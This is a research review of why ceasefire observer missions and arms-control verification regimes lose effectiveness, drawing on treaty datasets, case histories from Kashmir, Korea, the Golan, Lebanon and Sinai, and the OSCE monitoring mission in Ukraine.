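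Her 38% does not estimate how many observer missions are inert. Trade is a reasonable test for a trade body, although members may trade heavily for unrelated reasons. The equivalent test for a ceasefire mission would be whether the ceasefire holds, and a mission could pass for decades without affecting either army. Gray also notes that security organisations may be more likely than economic ones to be set up to lie dormant until members need them.

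*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026), a framework for policymakers, replaces Gray's earlier three categories with four states: life, stagnation, change and decline. She classifies an organisation by comparing its recent meetings and outputs with its own past. A ceasefire mission that keeps filing the usual number of reports would be in the "life" state even if nobody acted on them. Gray warns that a busy organisation may achieve little and that judging effectiveness requires separate criteria.

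The framework is more useful for deciding what to do about stagnation, because the remedy depends on the cause. Sometimes member states do not want the organisation to act, and then neither a redesign nor more money will help. In other cases they want it to act, but it lacks the staff or the skills. Stagnation can also be worth tolerating, because a dormant body keeps its legal authority and its contacts at low cost. Gray's example is the organisation that distributed Marshall Plan aid in Europe after 1948. When the aid wound down, its members kept meeting but achieved little until 1961, when they turned it into the OECD. A defender of an old observer mission could make the same argument, but this one success does not show how strong the argument is, because we would also need to know how many dormant organisations never revived.

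### What arms control treaties provide for

The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, maintains a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days analysing it in an online research sprint. Several teams then published short accounts of their findings. They had enough time to count clauses but little time to check how the database classified them, and the accounts differ on some details.

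*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analysed 99 provisions for checking compliance, which it calls mechanisms, in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In 95% of the bilateral mechanisms, the parties inspect each other. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for instance, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. International institutions carry out the inspections in 47.4% of the multilateral mechanisms and 4.9% of the bilateral ones.

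*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the numbers behind these percentages, although it counts 31 agreements for the same 99 mechanisms. Of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, 58 have the parties inspect each other. Of the 38 multilateral ones, 53% also use mutual inspection, 26% use a body that the treaty created, and 21% use an existing organisation. So even in multilateral treaties, mutual inspection is slightly more common than inspection by an institution.

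The usual explanation for this pattern is practical. Two governments can arrange visits to each other, but a hundred governments would need thousands of separate arrangements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. The pattern is too strong to be an accident, but the 61 bilateral mechanisms are far from independent decisions. Many come from agreements between Washington and Moscow, which reused arrangements from one treaty to the next. They are better evidence of what two well-matched rivals preferred than of what two other countries would choose.

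Institutions also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that transmit data, at eight to nine times the rate of parties that inspect each other. This makes sense for a permanent body that must watch many sites. But only 21 of the 99 mechanisms belong to institutions, so reclassifying a few clauses could change the ratio noticeably. By contrast, bilateral treaties contain all ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means and all seven that forbid hiding things from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspection body for AI.

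Many agreements have no inspectors. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, someone verifies what states declare. At the second, states report on themselves without verification. At the third, they can only raise concerns with each other, and at the lowest there is no oversight. Nearly 40% of the agreements are at the lowest level, more than at any other. This is a share of agreements, not of all regulated weapons as a heading in the article says. A short declaration therefore counts as much as the Chemical Weapons Convention, and several agreements may cover the same weapon.

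The same team found 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New UN missions also became less frequent, with 58 in the decade after the Cold War and 57 in the more than two decades since 2001, according to UN Today. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires a moment when rivals feel both vulnerable and able to trust each other. The dates fit that explanation, but the team did not measure trust. Governments may also have needed fewer new agreements once the treaties of the 1990s were in place.

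A third team tried to measure how strong verification is. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

- the number of mechanisms
- the depth of access
- whether inspections start automatically or on request
- how many stages of a weapon's life they cover
- the independence of the inspectors
- provisions on national technical means

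The 1991 US–Soviet treaty on strategic weapons, START I, scored highest, at 58.69. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 48.82, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system, scored 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored an average of 13.97 points higher than the others, with many exceptions. The paper attributes these exceptions to the politics of each negotiation.

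The method is not precise enough to justify two decimal places, because the team chose the weights. They gave the first four features more weight than the inspectors' independence, which favours treaties under which rivals inspect each other. The Antarctic Treaty scores only 17.35, although its Article VII gives observers complete freedom of access to all areas of Antarctica at any time. The team did publish a tool that lets readers change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

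High scores did not protect agreements from political change. The 1987 missile treaty, which ranked third, collapsed in 2019. New START, which ranked second, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the United States withdrew from the Iran deal. This suggests that a well-drafted text is not enough to keep verification going. The drafting may still have been useful, since good inspections may have made these agreements work for as long as governments wanted them.

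### Clauses on paper and findings in use

Treaty datasets record what inspectors may do, so an inspection right that nobody has ever used looks the same in them as one that inspectors use every week. Chennery and colleagues write that institutional bodies conduct 69% of challenge verifications, but the figure refers to nine of 13 provisions in treaty texts, whether or not anyone has invoked them. The intensity scores have the same limit. So does the UN mission dataset, which records which of 42 tasks the Security Council and other UN bodies assigned to each mission, but not whether the mission carried them out.

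The studies of peacekeeping and trade bodies measure results, but not the steps that lead to them. Fortna's data relate the presence of peacekeepers to the return of war, and Gray's relate an organisation's meetings to its members' trade. None of these datasets records whether a mission's findings changed what a government did.

To measure inertness, a dataset would need an entry for each serious finding that records when the mission reported it, whether it named a culprit, which governments or councils discussed it, and what they did in the following months. A mission may report few findings because the parties are complying or because it has become inert, so researchers would also have to record where the observers tried to go and who stopped them.

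## Case histories: ceasefire observers that stayed for decades

The history of a single mission can show what the datasets leave out, such as when a government stopped letting observers in and who still wanted them to stay. Four missions have lasted long enough for parts of them to visibly stop working: the UN observers in Kashmir, the armistice commission in Korea, and the UN forces on the Golan Heights and in southern Lebanon. A fifth, in Egypt's Sinai peninsula, has lasted more than forty years and still does most of what its founders intended.

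### Kashmir: access to half a border

India and Pakistan stopped their first war over Kashmir on 1 January 1949, and seven UN military observers arrived later that month. They became the UN Military Observer Group in India and Pakistan (UNMOGIP). In July the two armies drew a ceasefire line in the Karachi Agreement, and either army could ask the observers to investigate an alleged violation. Novosseloff records that in its early years the mission could also settle minor infractions by mediation. After the 1965 war it spent several months checking the new ceasefire, according to the Indian news site The Wire.

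The system broke down after the next war, in 1971. In the Simla Agreement of July 1972, India and Pakistan replaced the ceasefire line with a Line of Control and promised to settle their disputes bilaterally. India concluded that UNMOGIP's mandate had lapsed, and it has filed no complaints since January 1972. Pakistan disagrees and still files them. The UN maintains that only the Security Council can end the mission. Until it does, the observers are to watch the ceasefire of December 1971 "to the extent possible".

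The Wire reports that India bars the observers from patrolling, investigating or visiting the Line of Control on its side, and that India took back the Delhi bungalow in 2014 after they had occupied it rent-free for 65 years. The article, which is sympathetic to India's position, says Pakistan is also believed to keep them away from the line. Novosseloff, however, lists observation posts, field visits and investigations along the line among their duties.

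The UN Military Observer Group in India and Pakistan (UNMOGIP) lost access first, which weakened the rest of its work. An observer in Pakistani-held territory can examine a crater but cannot cross the Line of Control to find out which gun fired or whether it was returning fire. UNMOGIP also makes no regular report to the Security Council, so governments rarely have to respond to its findings.

Neither side relied much on the mission in the crisis of 2025. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and offered to join a neutral investigation. India refused the offer. Pakistan also reserved the right to suspend the Simla Agreement. In May the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and artillery, until their directors of military operations agreed by telephone to stop. President Trump announced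 the ceasefire. The two countries disagreed about who was responsible for an attack in the territory where UNMOGIP works, but UNMOGIP could not settle this, because it watches a ceasefire line and India does not recognise it.

India and Pakistan both have reasons to leave UNMOGIP in place. Pakistan treats its presence as evidence that Kashmir is still an international dispute. India would need a Security Council decision to close it, and a debate there would give Pakistan the international hearing India wants to avoid. The mission has no expiry date and cost only $10.5 million in 2022, so no government regularly has to vote for it or defend the expense.

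### Korea: a commission without inspections

The Korean armistice of 27 July 1953 barred both sides from reinforcing their armies, but allowed them to rotate soldiers and replace worn-out weapons one for one. To check compliance, the armistice set up the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, with twenty inspection teams. Ten had fixed posts at ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, and the other ten were mobile. The American-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the commission, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia.

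This gave each side two of the four members, and nobody could break a tie. The commission could find a violation only if at least one member voted against the side that had nominated it. The inspection teams were split evenly too. The UN Command complained that the Polish and Czechoslovak officers were helping the North to hide new weapons, and the South Korean government regarded them as spies. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it would suspend the inspections in the South. The teams there left in June, and those in the North withdrew as well. A year later the UN Command renounced the limit on new weapons, and in 1958 the United States brought nuclear weapons into South Korea.

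The commission stopped reaching agreed findings, then lost access, and finally lost the rule its inspectors were checking, yet it survived. Sweden and Switzerland had already suggested winding it up, but the armistice has no end date and neither side can amend it alone. After the Cold War, North Korea forced out the Czechoslovak and Polish delegations and stopped dealing with the commission. Swiss and Swedish officers, about five from each country, still live beside the border at Panmunjom. *United Nations Truce Supervision Organization* (Hilding Norberg, Mood and Bardalai, 2024) includes the commission in its count of 84 multinational missions deployed around the world.

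The officers now mostly observe what the UN Command and South Korea do, including military exercises. This has some value for the side that invites them, because a neutral witness can contradict false accusations. Full-scale war has not resumed in more than seventy years, but the inspections lasted less than three. The size of the two armies and the American commitment to defend the South are more likely reasons for the lack of war than anything the commission has done.

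### The Golan: a ceasefire designed for two armies

Israel and Syria signed a US-brokered disengagement agreement in May 1974. It drew two lines across the Golan Heights and reserved the strip between them for the UN Disengagement Observer Force (UNDOF). It also limited each army's troops and weapons behind the lines and required UN observers to inspect those areas at least every fifteen days. *UNDOF and the Limits of Peacekeeping Reform* (Salama, 2026) follows the mission through a decade of UN reports. Salama argues that the agreement assumed both governments controlled their armies and were anxious to avoid a war, and that these assumptions held for about three decades.

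By 2014, during Syria's civil war, armed groups that had signed no agreement held villages in and around the strip. That August and September they attacked UN positions, took Fijian peacekeepers hostage and besieged Filipino soldiers. UNDOF withdrew from most of the Syrian side. It reoccupied one camp there in November 2016 but returned more widely only after Syrian government forces retook the south in 2018. Even then, both armies kept banned weapons in the zones where arms were limited and obstructed patrols. In one reporting period, Israeli soldiers refused 33 times to open the gates in their border fence to UN patrols, and the patrols turned back each time.

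In December 2024 the Syrian government fell, and Israeli troops moved into the strip within days. Israel called this a temporary defence against armed groups. Eleven months later it had ten positions on the Syrian side, eight of them in the strip. Neither side had facilitated the fortnightly inspections since 8 December 2024.

The failure in this case was in the Security Council's response, which counts against the view that missions become inert mainly because they fail to name culprits. UNDOF saw the breach, told the Israeli army that it was violating the agreement, and reported it to the council, and there was never any doubt about who was responsible. Days after the incursion, the council renewed the mission for six months in essentially the same words as before, and no member tabled a resolution condemning the violation.

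Salama explains the renewals as a "negative-consensus equilibrium", in which nobody thinks the arrangement is ideal but everybody fears the alternatives. UNDOF hardly restricts Israel, and it helps Syria maintain its legal claim to the Golan. Syria's new authorities, who had no ties to the government that signed the agreement, said they would honour it even while Israeli troops were inside the strip. Changing the mission's tasks would require both parties' consent and reopen the question of who owns the Golan, which Israel annexed in 1981.

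Salama's account of why the mandate has not changed is persuasive. Its claims about motives are weaker, because Salama infers them from public documents and votes, and governments that privately found UNDOF useful would have voted the same way.

### Lebanon: calm on the border, weapons behind it

The UN created its Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) after Israel invaded the country in 1978. In its first report on the force, the UN said UNIFIL would need the Security Council's full backing, the cooperation of all parties and the ability to work as an integrated military unit. Novosseloff judges that none of these conditions was ever met before 2006.

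In 2006 Israel fought a month-long war with Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese movement. The war ended with Security Council Resolution 1701, which gave UNIFIL the job of monitoring the end of hostilities, supporting the Lebanese army as it moved into the south, and helping it keep the area free of all weapons except those of the Lebanese government and the UN. The force grew to more than 10,000 soldiers. It chaired regular meetings between Lebanese and Israeli officers, which were the only direct contact between the two armies.

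The border became much quieter, but Hezbollah rearmed. UNIFIL depended on the Lebanese army to enter private property, and the army was unwilling to confront Hezbollah. Residents also often blocked UNIFIL's patrols. When Israel exposed tunnels under the border in December 2018, UNIFIL confirmed them and said that those crossing into Israel violated the resolution. It also reported Israel's frequent flights over Lebanon as violations. Neither finding led to action that stopped the conduct. UNIFIL had poor access to some places throughout, but the lack of a response to violations it did confirm was at least as damaging.

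Israel cites Hezbollah's build-up as proof that the mission failed. The force's commander, Major General Diodato Abagnara, replies, "My mandate is not to disarm Hezbollah," in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *UN peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon* (2026). He is right about the mandate, which gave UNIFIL a supporting role, but Israel's complaint is about what the whole arrangement was supposed to achieve. When the partner it supports will not act, a force can carry out its own tasks correctly for years while the arrangement fails to achieve its purpose.

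In August 2025 the Security Council gave way to American and Israeli demands and voted to end the mission on 31 December 2026. The Lebanese army was supposed to take over, but another war between Israel and Hezbollah began in March 2026, and Israel now occupies large parts of the south. UNIFIL's remaining 7,500 peacekeepers are due to start leaving on 1 January.

UNIFIL still has no agreed successor. The Security Council has not acted on three options for a future UN presence, according to EconoTimes' *Lebanon Has No Approved Plan to Replace UN Peacekeepers After 2026* (2026). In November its fifteen members reaffirmed their support for UNIFIL. Naharnet's *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon* (2026) reports that the council's president would not comment when asked whether this support extended beyond the closing date. Lebanon is pressing for another force under a UN mandate,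 as Kossaify (2026) reports in *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*.

France is drafting a resolution that would delay the full withdrawal by six months, according to a newspaper report republished by MTV Lebanon (2026). *France Aims to Merge US-Israel-Lebanon Deal With UNSC Resolution 1701* (Ditz, 2026) describes the draft as an attempt to reconcile Resolution 1701 with a framework that Israel, Lebanon and the United States agreed in June. Ditz writes that the framework makes Israel's withdrawal gradual and dependent on conditions that nobody has yet defined. On 3 December France was reportedly still working on the text.

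### Why renewal is easier than change

Novosseloff compared six older missions: the three UN missions above and those in Jerusalem, Cyprus and Western Sahara. In 2022 the six made up half of the UN's peacekeeping operations but had only about 16% of the staff. She found that the permanent members of the Security Council draft the renewals and that negotiators usually aim to avoid any change. The UN's 2017 review of UNIFIL could not consider the mandate because council members did not want to open that discussion. The mandate of the UN mission in Western Sahara stayed the same even after the United States recognised Morocco's claim to the territory in 2020, a major change in the conflict.

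She also describes how host governments can end up supervising the missions, instead of the other way around. Because the council cannot credibly threaten to withdraw these missions, the governments can watch them closely and object to even minor patrols. None of the six missions had a plan for closing when she wrote.

This evidence favours political explanations over bureaucratic ones. Salama argues this against Gray's work on "zombie" organisations and against Barnett and Finnemore. UNDOF carries out its narrow tasks competently, and the obstacles come from outside, so better staff would not open the gates on the Golan. His evidence is less suited to ruling out bureaucratic self-interest, however, because UN reports seldom discuss what UN officials stand to gain from a mission's survival.

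The rules for ending a mission also differ, and they affect who has to act. The budgets in the table are Novosseloff's figures for 2022.

| Mission | Annual cost | How it continues | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNMOGIP | $10.5 million | No expiry date | A Security Council decision |
| Korean commission | Its members pay for their few officers | No expiry date | A new settlement, or the departure of its members |
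| UNDOF | $65.5 million | Renewal every six months | A failed renewal, or loss of consent |
| UNIFIL | $510.2 million | Yearly renewal until 2025 | The council's vote of August 2025 |

UNIFIL is the only one of the four missions with a closing date. It is also by far the most expensive, and the Security Council voted on its mandate every year. UNDOF's mandate also had an expiry date, but that did not make the council reconsider the mission. This suggests that an expiry clause helps only when a powerful government wants to use it, as the United States did with UNIFIL.

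### Sinai: a mission that both parties wanted

Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979 that called for UN forces and observers in Sinai. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty, and the Security Council could not agree to send them. So in 1981 Egypt and Israel created their own organisation, the Multinational Force and Observers, with American help. It began work in April 1982, when Israel completed its withdrawal. Egypt, Israel and the United States pay most of its costs in equal shares, and the United States also supplies the civilian observers and some of the soldiers.

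On paper the mission resembles UNDOF. Both grew out of American mediation in the 1970s, and both monitor zones where an agreement limits troops and weapons. The Sinai observers check the zones at least twice a month, about as often as the Golan inspectors were supposed to. They must also make an extra check within 48 hours of a request from either government. The Security Council has no more control over the Sinai treaty than over the Golan agreement.

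Yet the treaty lets Egypt and Israel revise its security terms for Sinai by mutual agreement, and they have done so repeatedly. In 2005 Israel agreed that Egypt could station 750 border guards beside Gaza, in a zone where the treaty allowed only civilian police. When jihadist groups became active in Sinai in the 2010s, Israel let Egypt bring in far larger forces to fight them, and the observers adjusted their work. This weakens Salama's argument that a treaty freezes a mission. Under a treaty, change depends on the parties agreeing, which they could not do on the Golan.

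Shared interest therefore explains more of the Sinai record than the inspection rules do. Egypt had recovered its territory, Israel had removed its strongest neighbour from the conflict, and both received large amounts of American aid. The best evidence that they valued the mission came in the early 2000s, when the US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, wanted to withdraw the American soldiers. Egypt and Israel both objected, and a reduced contingent stayed. In Lebanon, by contrast, one party lobbied for the mission's closure.

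The design probably still helped. No outside power can veto the mission's renewal, and governments that pay for observers have some reason to read their reports. But the founders adopted it because the UN route had failed, and two governments that did not want a monitor would have been unlikely to agree to pay for one. The mission has also had an easier job than the others, since it verifies a settled border between states at peace. In 2025 Israeli officials accused Egypt of exceeding the agreed limits in Sinai. A sustained dispute of that kind would be a harder test than most the mission has faced.

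### The case for a quiet mission

UN officials reject the charge that their long-running missions do nothing. When a reporter raised it around 2018, Bintou Keita, then the UN's assistant secretary-general for peacekeeping, said the question should be "if they are not there, what would happen", according to The Statesman. She said that local and regional politics had frozen the conflicts, and that the missions reduced violence that might otherwise have escalated. She added that governments that failed to settle their disputes were using the missions as scapegoats.

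There are good reasons to agree with her. A mission's staff cannot decide who owns Kashmir or the Golan, so it makes little sense to judge them by whether those disputes have been settled. Even if peacekeepers delay settlements, as Greig and Diehl argue, they may save lives in the meantime. Novosseloff notes that the conflict in Cyprus last killed someone in 1996.

Much of this work is carrying messages. A 2018 independent review of UNDOF found that the mission had several times cleared up misunderstandings between Israel and Syria, which had no formal way to meet through the mission. Such successes are hard to see because the result is that nothing happens. Publicising them could also embarrass the officers who used the channel.

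The strongest evidence for UNIFIL's value is the 17 years between the 2006 war and October 2023, when its peacekeepers say they helped preserve calm. The mission remains useful during the occupation, because about 11,000 people in a handful of villages depend on its escorts for the convoys that connect them with the rest of Lebanon. As an Israeli drone flew overhead, a farmer harvesting olives near the occupied area told the Associated Press that he felt safer when he saw patrols.

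Not all the older missions have become inert, either. Hilding Norberg and colleagues report that UNTSO, the observer mission based in Jerusalem, has sent officers to help start or reinforce at least 14 other missions. Two of the three held senior UN posts in the region, one of them as head of UNTSO, so they know the work well but are not impartial.

Critics often miss that a mission can be inert as an observer and still be useful as a messenger, an escort or a reassuring presence, and the defence is convincing on this point. But if UNDOF is now valuable for its telephone line to each army, that does not justify describing it as a working inspection system, and governments should not count on it to expose a violation in a way that brings consequences.

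Later events have also weakened some of the defence. When Novosseloff praised the unprecedented calm in southern Lebanon in April 2022, the border had been quiet for almost sixteen years. Hezbollah and Israel have since fought two wars across it. The calm saved lives, but part of it may have come from both sides' fear of repeating the 2006 war, and Hezbollah used those years to arm.

### The same border without observers

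We cannot answer Keita's question from these histories, though it is the right one to ask. Nobody can observe what would have happened on the Golan from 1974 to 2011 without UNDOF, or in southern Lebanon after 2006 without UNIFIL. The closest available comparisons are with periods or places that had no mission, and each comparison is flawed.

In May 1967 Egypt told an earlier UN force to leave Sinai, and war broke out on 5 June. Egypt expelled the force during a confrontation that was already escalating, so the expulsion may have been a step towards war more than its cause. The outbreak of war is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the force had been keeping the peace. UNDOF was absent from most of the Syrian side of the Golan between 2014 and 2018, and Israel and Syria did not go to war there, but the Syrian army was too busy fighting for its own survival to attack Israel.

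Israeli and Syrian forces fought each other in Lebanon in 1982, while the Golan, where the UN force UNDOF was stationed, stayed quiet. UNDOF may be part of the reason, but both governments also had more to fear from a war on the Golan, where Israeli troops were within reach of Damascus.

Changes in violence while a mission stays the same are better evidence of what causes it. India counted more than 5,000 ceasefire violations along the Line of Control and the adjoining border in 2020. In February 2021 the Indian and Pakistani armies renewed their ceasefire directly with each other, and the firing almost stopped. UNMOGIP was there before and after, so its presence cannot explain the change. It might still have kept violations lower in both periods, although it is hard to see how without access to the Indian side.

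Comparing the border before and after UNIFIL leaves will be a poor test of whether the peacekeepers reduced fighting, because the force is leaving during an Israeli occupation, with Hezbollah still armed. If fighting gets worse in 2027, supporters will say the peacekeepers had been holding it back, and critics will point out that two wars began while the force was there.

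## Mission records and staff interviews: the OSCE in Ukraine

The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission, sent to Ukraine in 2014, kept unusually full records. For almost eight years it reported nearly every day on the firing its patrols heard, the weapons they saw and the places where armed men turned them back. Former staff have since described how the mission worked. These records and accounts show which links in the chain failed, which cannot be learned by comparing borders with and without observers.

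### A mandate older than the war

Switzerland, which chaired the OSCE in 2014, proposed the mission that February, days after Ukraine's president fled Kyiv. All 57 participating states had to agree. *A Peaceful Presence*, the OSCE's official history of the mission's first five years, includes recollections from two officials who took part in the talks. Thomas Greminger, the Swiss diplomat who chaired them, recalls that Switzerland's president persuaded Vladimir Putin that monitors could help protect Ukraine's Russian speakers. With Germany's backing, the Swiss also persuaded Kyiv to accept a vague description of where the monitors would work. Lamberto Zannier, then the OSCE's secretary general, remembers Russia's ambassador asking how many Russians could join. Zannier replied that it would depend on Russia's contribution to the budget, and that answer seemed enough to end Moscow's opposition.

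The states reached agreement on 21 March, three days after Russia formally annexed Crimea. Russia attached a statement that the mandate did not cover Crimea, and Ukraine, the United States and Canada attached statements that it did. The first monitors reached Kyiv within 24 hours. One hundred monitors were to spend six months gathering information, establishing facts, monitoring human rights and encouraging dialogue. They had no ceasefire to watch because the war in the Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east, had not begun.

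Fighting broke out in April 2014. Representatives of Ukraine, Russia and the OSCE signed the Minsk agreements in September 2014 and February 2015, as did leaders of the Russian-backed forces that had seized parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. The agreements called for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons, and assigned the OSCE to check both. Russia signed but denied being a party to the war.

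The mission now had a different purpose under the same mandate, which the states extended every year without changing its content. In *Presence without Power*, Friedrich and Mackiewicz (2025) attribute this to the states' fear that the 57 of them would not all agree again. Their paper, for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin think tank, draws on published research and nine interviews with former staff and officials. The OSCE's history treats the mandate's broad wording as an advantage, because the mission could take on the Minsk tasks without new negotiations. This saved time, but it left the mission's leaders to decide what the new job involved. According to Friedrich and Mackiewicz, the leaders never wrote an implementation plan, the document that normally turns a mandate into tasks. Some monitors could not explain to people living near the front why they were there.

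### What the Minsk agreements left open

The agreements did not define a ceasefire violation. Alexander Hug, who was one of the mission's deputy chief monitors, notes in *Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification and the Use of Technology* that the agreements mostly used phrases such as "ban on firing" and "comprehensive ceasefire". The monitors had to work out their own method, which was to count the explosions and bursts of fire they saw or heard.

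The line of contact between the two sides was also unstable. In September 2014 the negotiators set out a line of 482 km, and both sides were to pull guns larger than 100 mm back at least 15 km from it. By February 2015 the Russian-backed forces had taken the rest of Donetsk airport and pushed towards the railway junction of Debaltseve. After that the signatories disagreed about where the line ran, and so about which guns were too close to it.

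To verify the withdrawal, the mission also needed to know the number, types and locations of each side's weapons at the start. A supplementary document of September 2015 required both sides to supply this information, but more than three years later they still had not. Monitors could confirm that a howitzer was in a warehouse on a particular day, but not that it was the one that had left the front.

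Weapons could also arrive from outside. The September 2014 agreement called for permanent monitoring of the border between Ukraine and Russia, but the February 2015 agreement left this out. Russian-backed forces controlled the Ukrainian side of a 409 km stretch of the border. Even if monitors had counted every gun near the front, they would have learned little about how many more were on their way.

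Finally, the agreements set no penalty for violations and made nobody responsible for identifying who had committed them. The OSCE concedes in its written history that there were "few consequences for those who broke the rules", even when the mission had clear evidence. A former mission member told Friedrich and Mackiewicz that the number of recorded violations did not matter without political follow-up. The European Union had linked its sanctions on Russia to the Minsk agreements, but no rule required it to tighten them when monitors reported a violation.

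The Joint Centre for Control and Coordination, which began with about 75 Russian and 75 Ukrainian officers, came closest to enforcing the agreements. Its role was never clear. The two contingents gradually moved to opposite sides of the line, and the Russians left Ukrainian-held territory in December 2017.

The mission's records suggest that clearer rules alone would not have been enough. In September 2016 the signatories agreed to pull their forces back from three named places. They soon declared the withdrawal complete in two of them, Zolote and Petrivske, but then gradually moved back in. At the third, Stanytsia Luhanska, little happened until Ukraine's new president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, took it up in 2019. The signatories also repeatedly recommitted to the general ceasefire, for Easter, the harvest or the start of the school year, and each time firing fell for a while and then rose again.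 Commanders could evidently stop most of the shooting when their leaders wanted them to, whether or not anyone had defined a violation.

### What the violation counts measure

| Year | Ceasefire violations recorded |
|---|---|
| 2015 (incomplete) | 78,211 |
| 2016 | 316,397 |
| 2017 | 401,336 |
| 2018 | 312,544 |
| 2019 | 299,633 |

These figures come from the OSCE's history. Friedrich and Mackiewicz give a total of over 1.5 million for 2016 to 2021. The first four years account for 1.33 million, so the count must have fallen steeply in 2020 and 2021. Anyone who took it as a measure of the danger would have thought the conflict was fading shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion.

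The count also has technical weaknesses. In *Achievements and Limitations of the OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine*, a 2021 report from the Swedish research centre SCEEUS, the political scientist Andreas Umland points out that a single shot in a training exercise could count as much as hostile artillery fire. A shell noticed by several monitors or sensors could be counted more than once. The fighters may also have learned the patrols' routines. The OSCE describes the figures as indicative. They are good enough to show where fighting was concentrated and whether it was rising or falling there, but are a poor guide to how serious it was. Verjee and Sticher, in *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, recommend using technology to examine the important violations instead of trying to record everything.

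This matters for one of GPPi's main proposals. Friedrich and Mackiewicz suggest that economic sanctions on Russia could take effect automatically once violations of a future ceasefire pass an agreed threshold. This would remove the need for a new political decision after each violation, but it would require a definition of a violation, a count that does not depend on where the cameras are, and a finding about who fired, all of which the mission lacked. Without these, either side could try to push the number over the threshold or dispute it afterwards.

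### Where patrols could not go

The mandate called for monitors to have safe access throughout Ukraine, and the Minsk signatories had agreed that obstructing them was itself a violation. But in 2015 one commander tapped his rifle and told monitors that "Mr. Kalashnikov decides who goes where." The OSCE's *Restrictions to SMM's freedom of movement and other impediments* counts 692 restrictions in the first half of 2016. In 56% of cases, armed men or soldiers refused access outright. In most of the others, they imposed conditions, such as an escort or a vehicle search, or kept the patrol waiting unreasonably long.

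| Who controlled the area | All restrictions | Share of all restrictions | Share of restrictions on weapons checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-backed forces in Donetsk | 353 | 51% | 35% |
| Russian-backed forces in Luhansk | 199 | 29% | 36% |
| Ukrainian government | 99 | 14% | 29% |
| Neither side, or unclear | 41 | 6% | 0% |

About 80% of the restrictions occurred in areas outside government control. Ukrainian forces were responsible for a larger share of the 106 restrictions that involved heavy weapons. By late 2020, areas outside government control accounted for 93% of all restrictions.

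Most of these figures are counts, so they depend partly on how often patrols tried to enter. For the border, the mission also recorded its attempts. In those six months it tried to visit border areas outside government control 253 times, and armed men restricted 82 of those visits, refusing 65 outright. From March to June no patrol could reach the crossing at Chervonyi Zhovten. Even a patrol that got through with an escort was of limited use, because the escort and any delay on the way warned the armed groups where it was going.

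The OSCE's report concludes that both sides obstructed monitors "when they have something to hide", and some of its examples fit this well. On 17 February an armed man kept a patrol out of a shooting range at Buhaivka, and aerial images taken the next day showed 12 howitzers there that should have been further back. Near Yasynuvata, where fighting had increased, patrols met 36 restrictions between mid-March and early June, but only one during an Easter truce of about ten days in that period. However, the report does not give the share of refused sites where banned weapons were later found, and soldiers may also bar outsiders during fighting to protect positions that the agreements allowed. The drop in restrictions during the truce is stronger evidence than the individual cases, but it fits both hiding violations and protecting permitted positions.

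Complaints sometimes worked. In April 2016 the mission set up a team to raise each refusal with the joint centre, and over the next two months this got patrols through at least 15 times, after some delay. The Donetsk forces also stopped demanding monitors' passports at checkpoints. The joint centre could settle a dispute about documents, but it usually responded to more serious incidents with a letter reminding commanders of the mandate.

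### Two checkpoints on a long border

In July 2014 the OSCE's members agreed to send a separate observer mission to the Russian side of the border. Its observers worked at only two checkpoints, Gukovo and Donetsk (a Russian town, not the Ukrainian city). SCEEUS reports, citing Ukraine's foreign ministry, that the area they covered was 40 metres wide, or about one ten-thousandth of the stretch of border outside Ukrainian control. They could not move freely around the checkpoints. The mission lasted until 2021.

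Umland calls the border mission a "fig leaf" that let Moscow present the border as monitored, and says the Kremlin used the mission's reports to support its claim that Russia was not involved in the war. He infers that Russia meant the mission to conceal, but the harm did not depend on Russia's motives. The observers could truthfully report that they had seen no tanks at Gukovo, and a reader unfamiliar with the geography might conclude that no tanks had crossed the border. Access to a place where violations are unlikely can therefore mislead more than an open refusal, which at least makes clear that something is unobserved.

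### Cameras, drones and satellites

The mission increasingly used technology to watch places that patrols could not reach. In October 2014 Germany, France, Italy and Russia offered it military drones. The drones would have come with armed, uniformed staff, and accepting them would have required a new mandate from all 57 states. The OSCE hired civilian drones from a private company instead, and the first flew on 23 October. No OSCE mission had used them before. The mission later added cheaper short-range models, cameras near the front line and satellite images from the European Union and the United States.

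Fighters interfered with most of this equipment. In the first half of 2016 they jammed the mission's drones 30 times, shot at them at least six times and prevented eight launches. On 27 May the mission lost a long-range drone minutes after it spotted an anti-aircraft missile system in territory held by the Donetsk forces. The same forces cut the power to a relay station for more than three weeks, which shut down cameras near Donetsk airport, one of the worst areas of fighting. In 2017 the Luhansk forces used a laser to blind a camera at Stanytsia Luhanska. By late 2020 only four of the mission's 27 cameras were in areas outside government control, because the forces there would not help install more.

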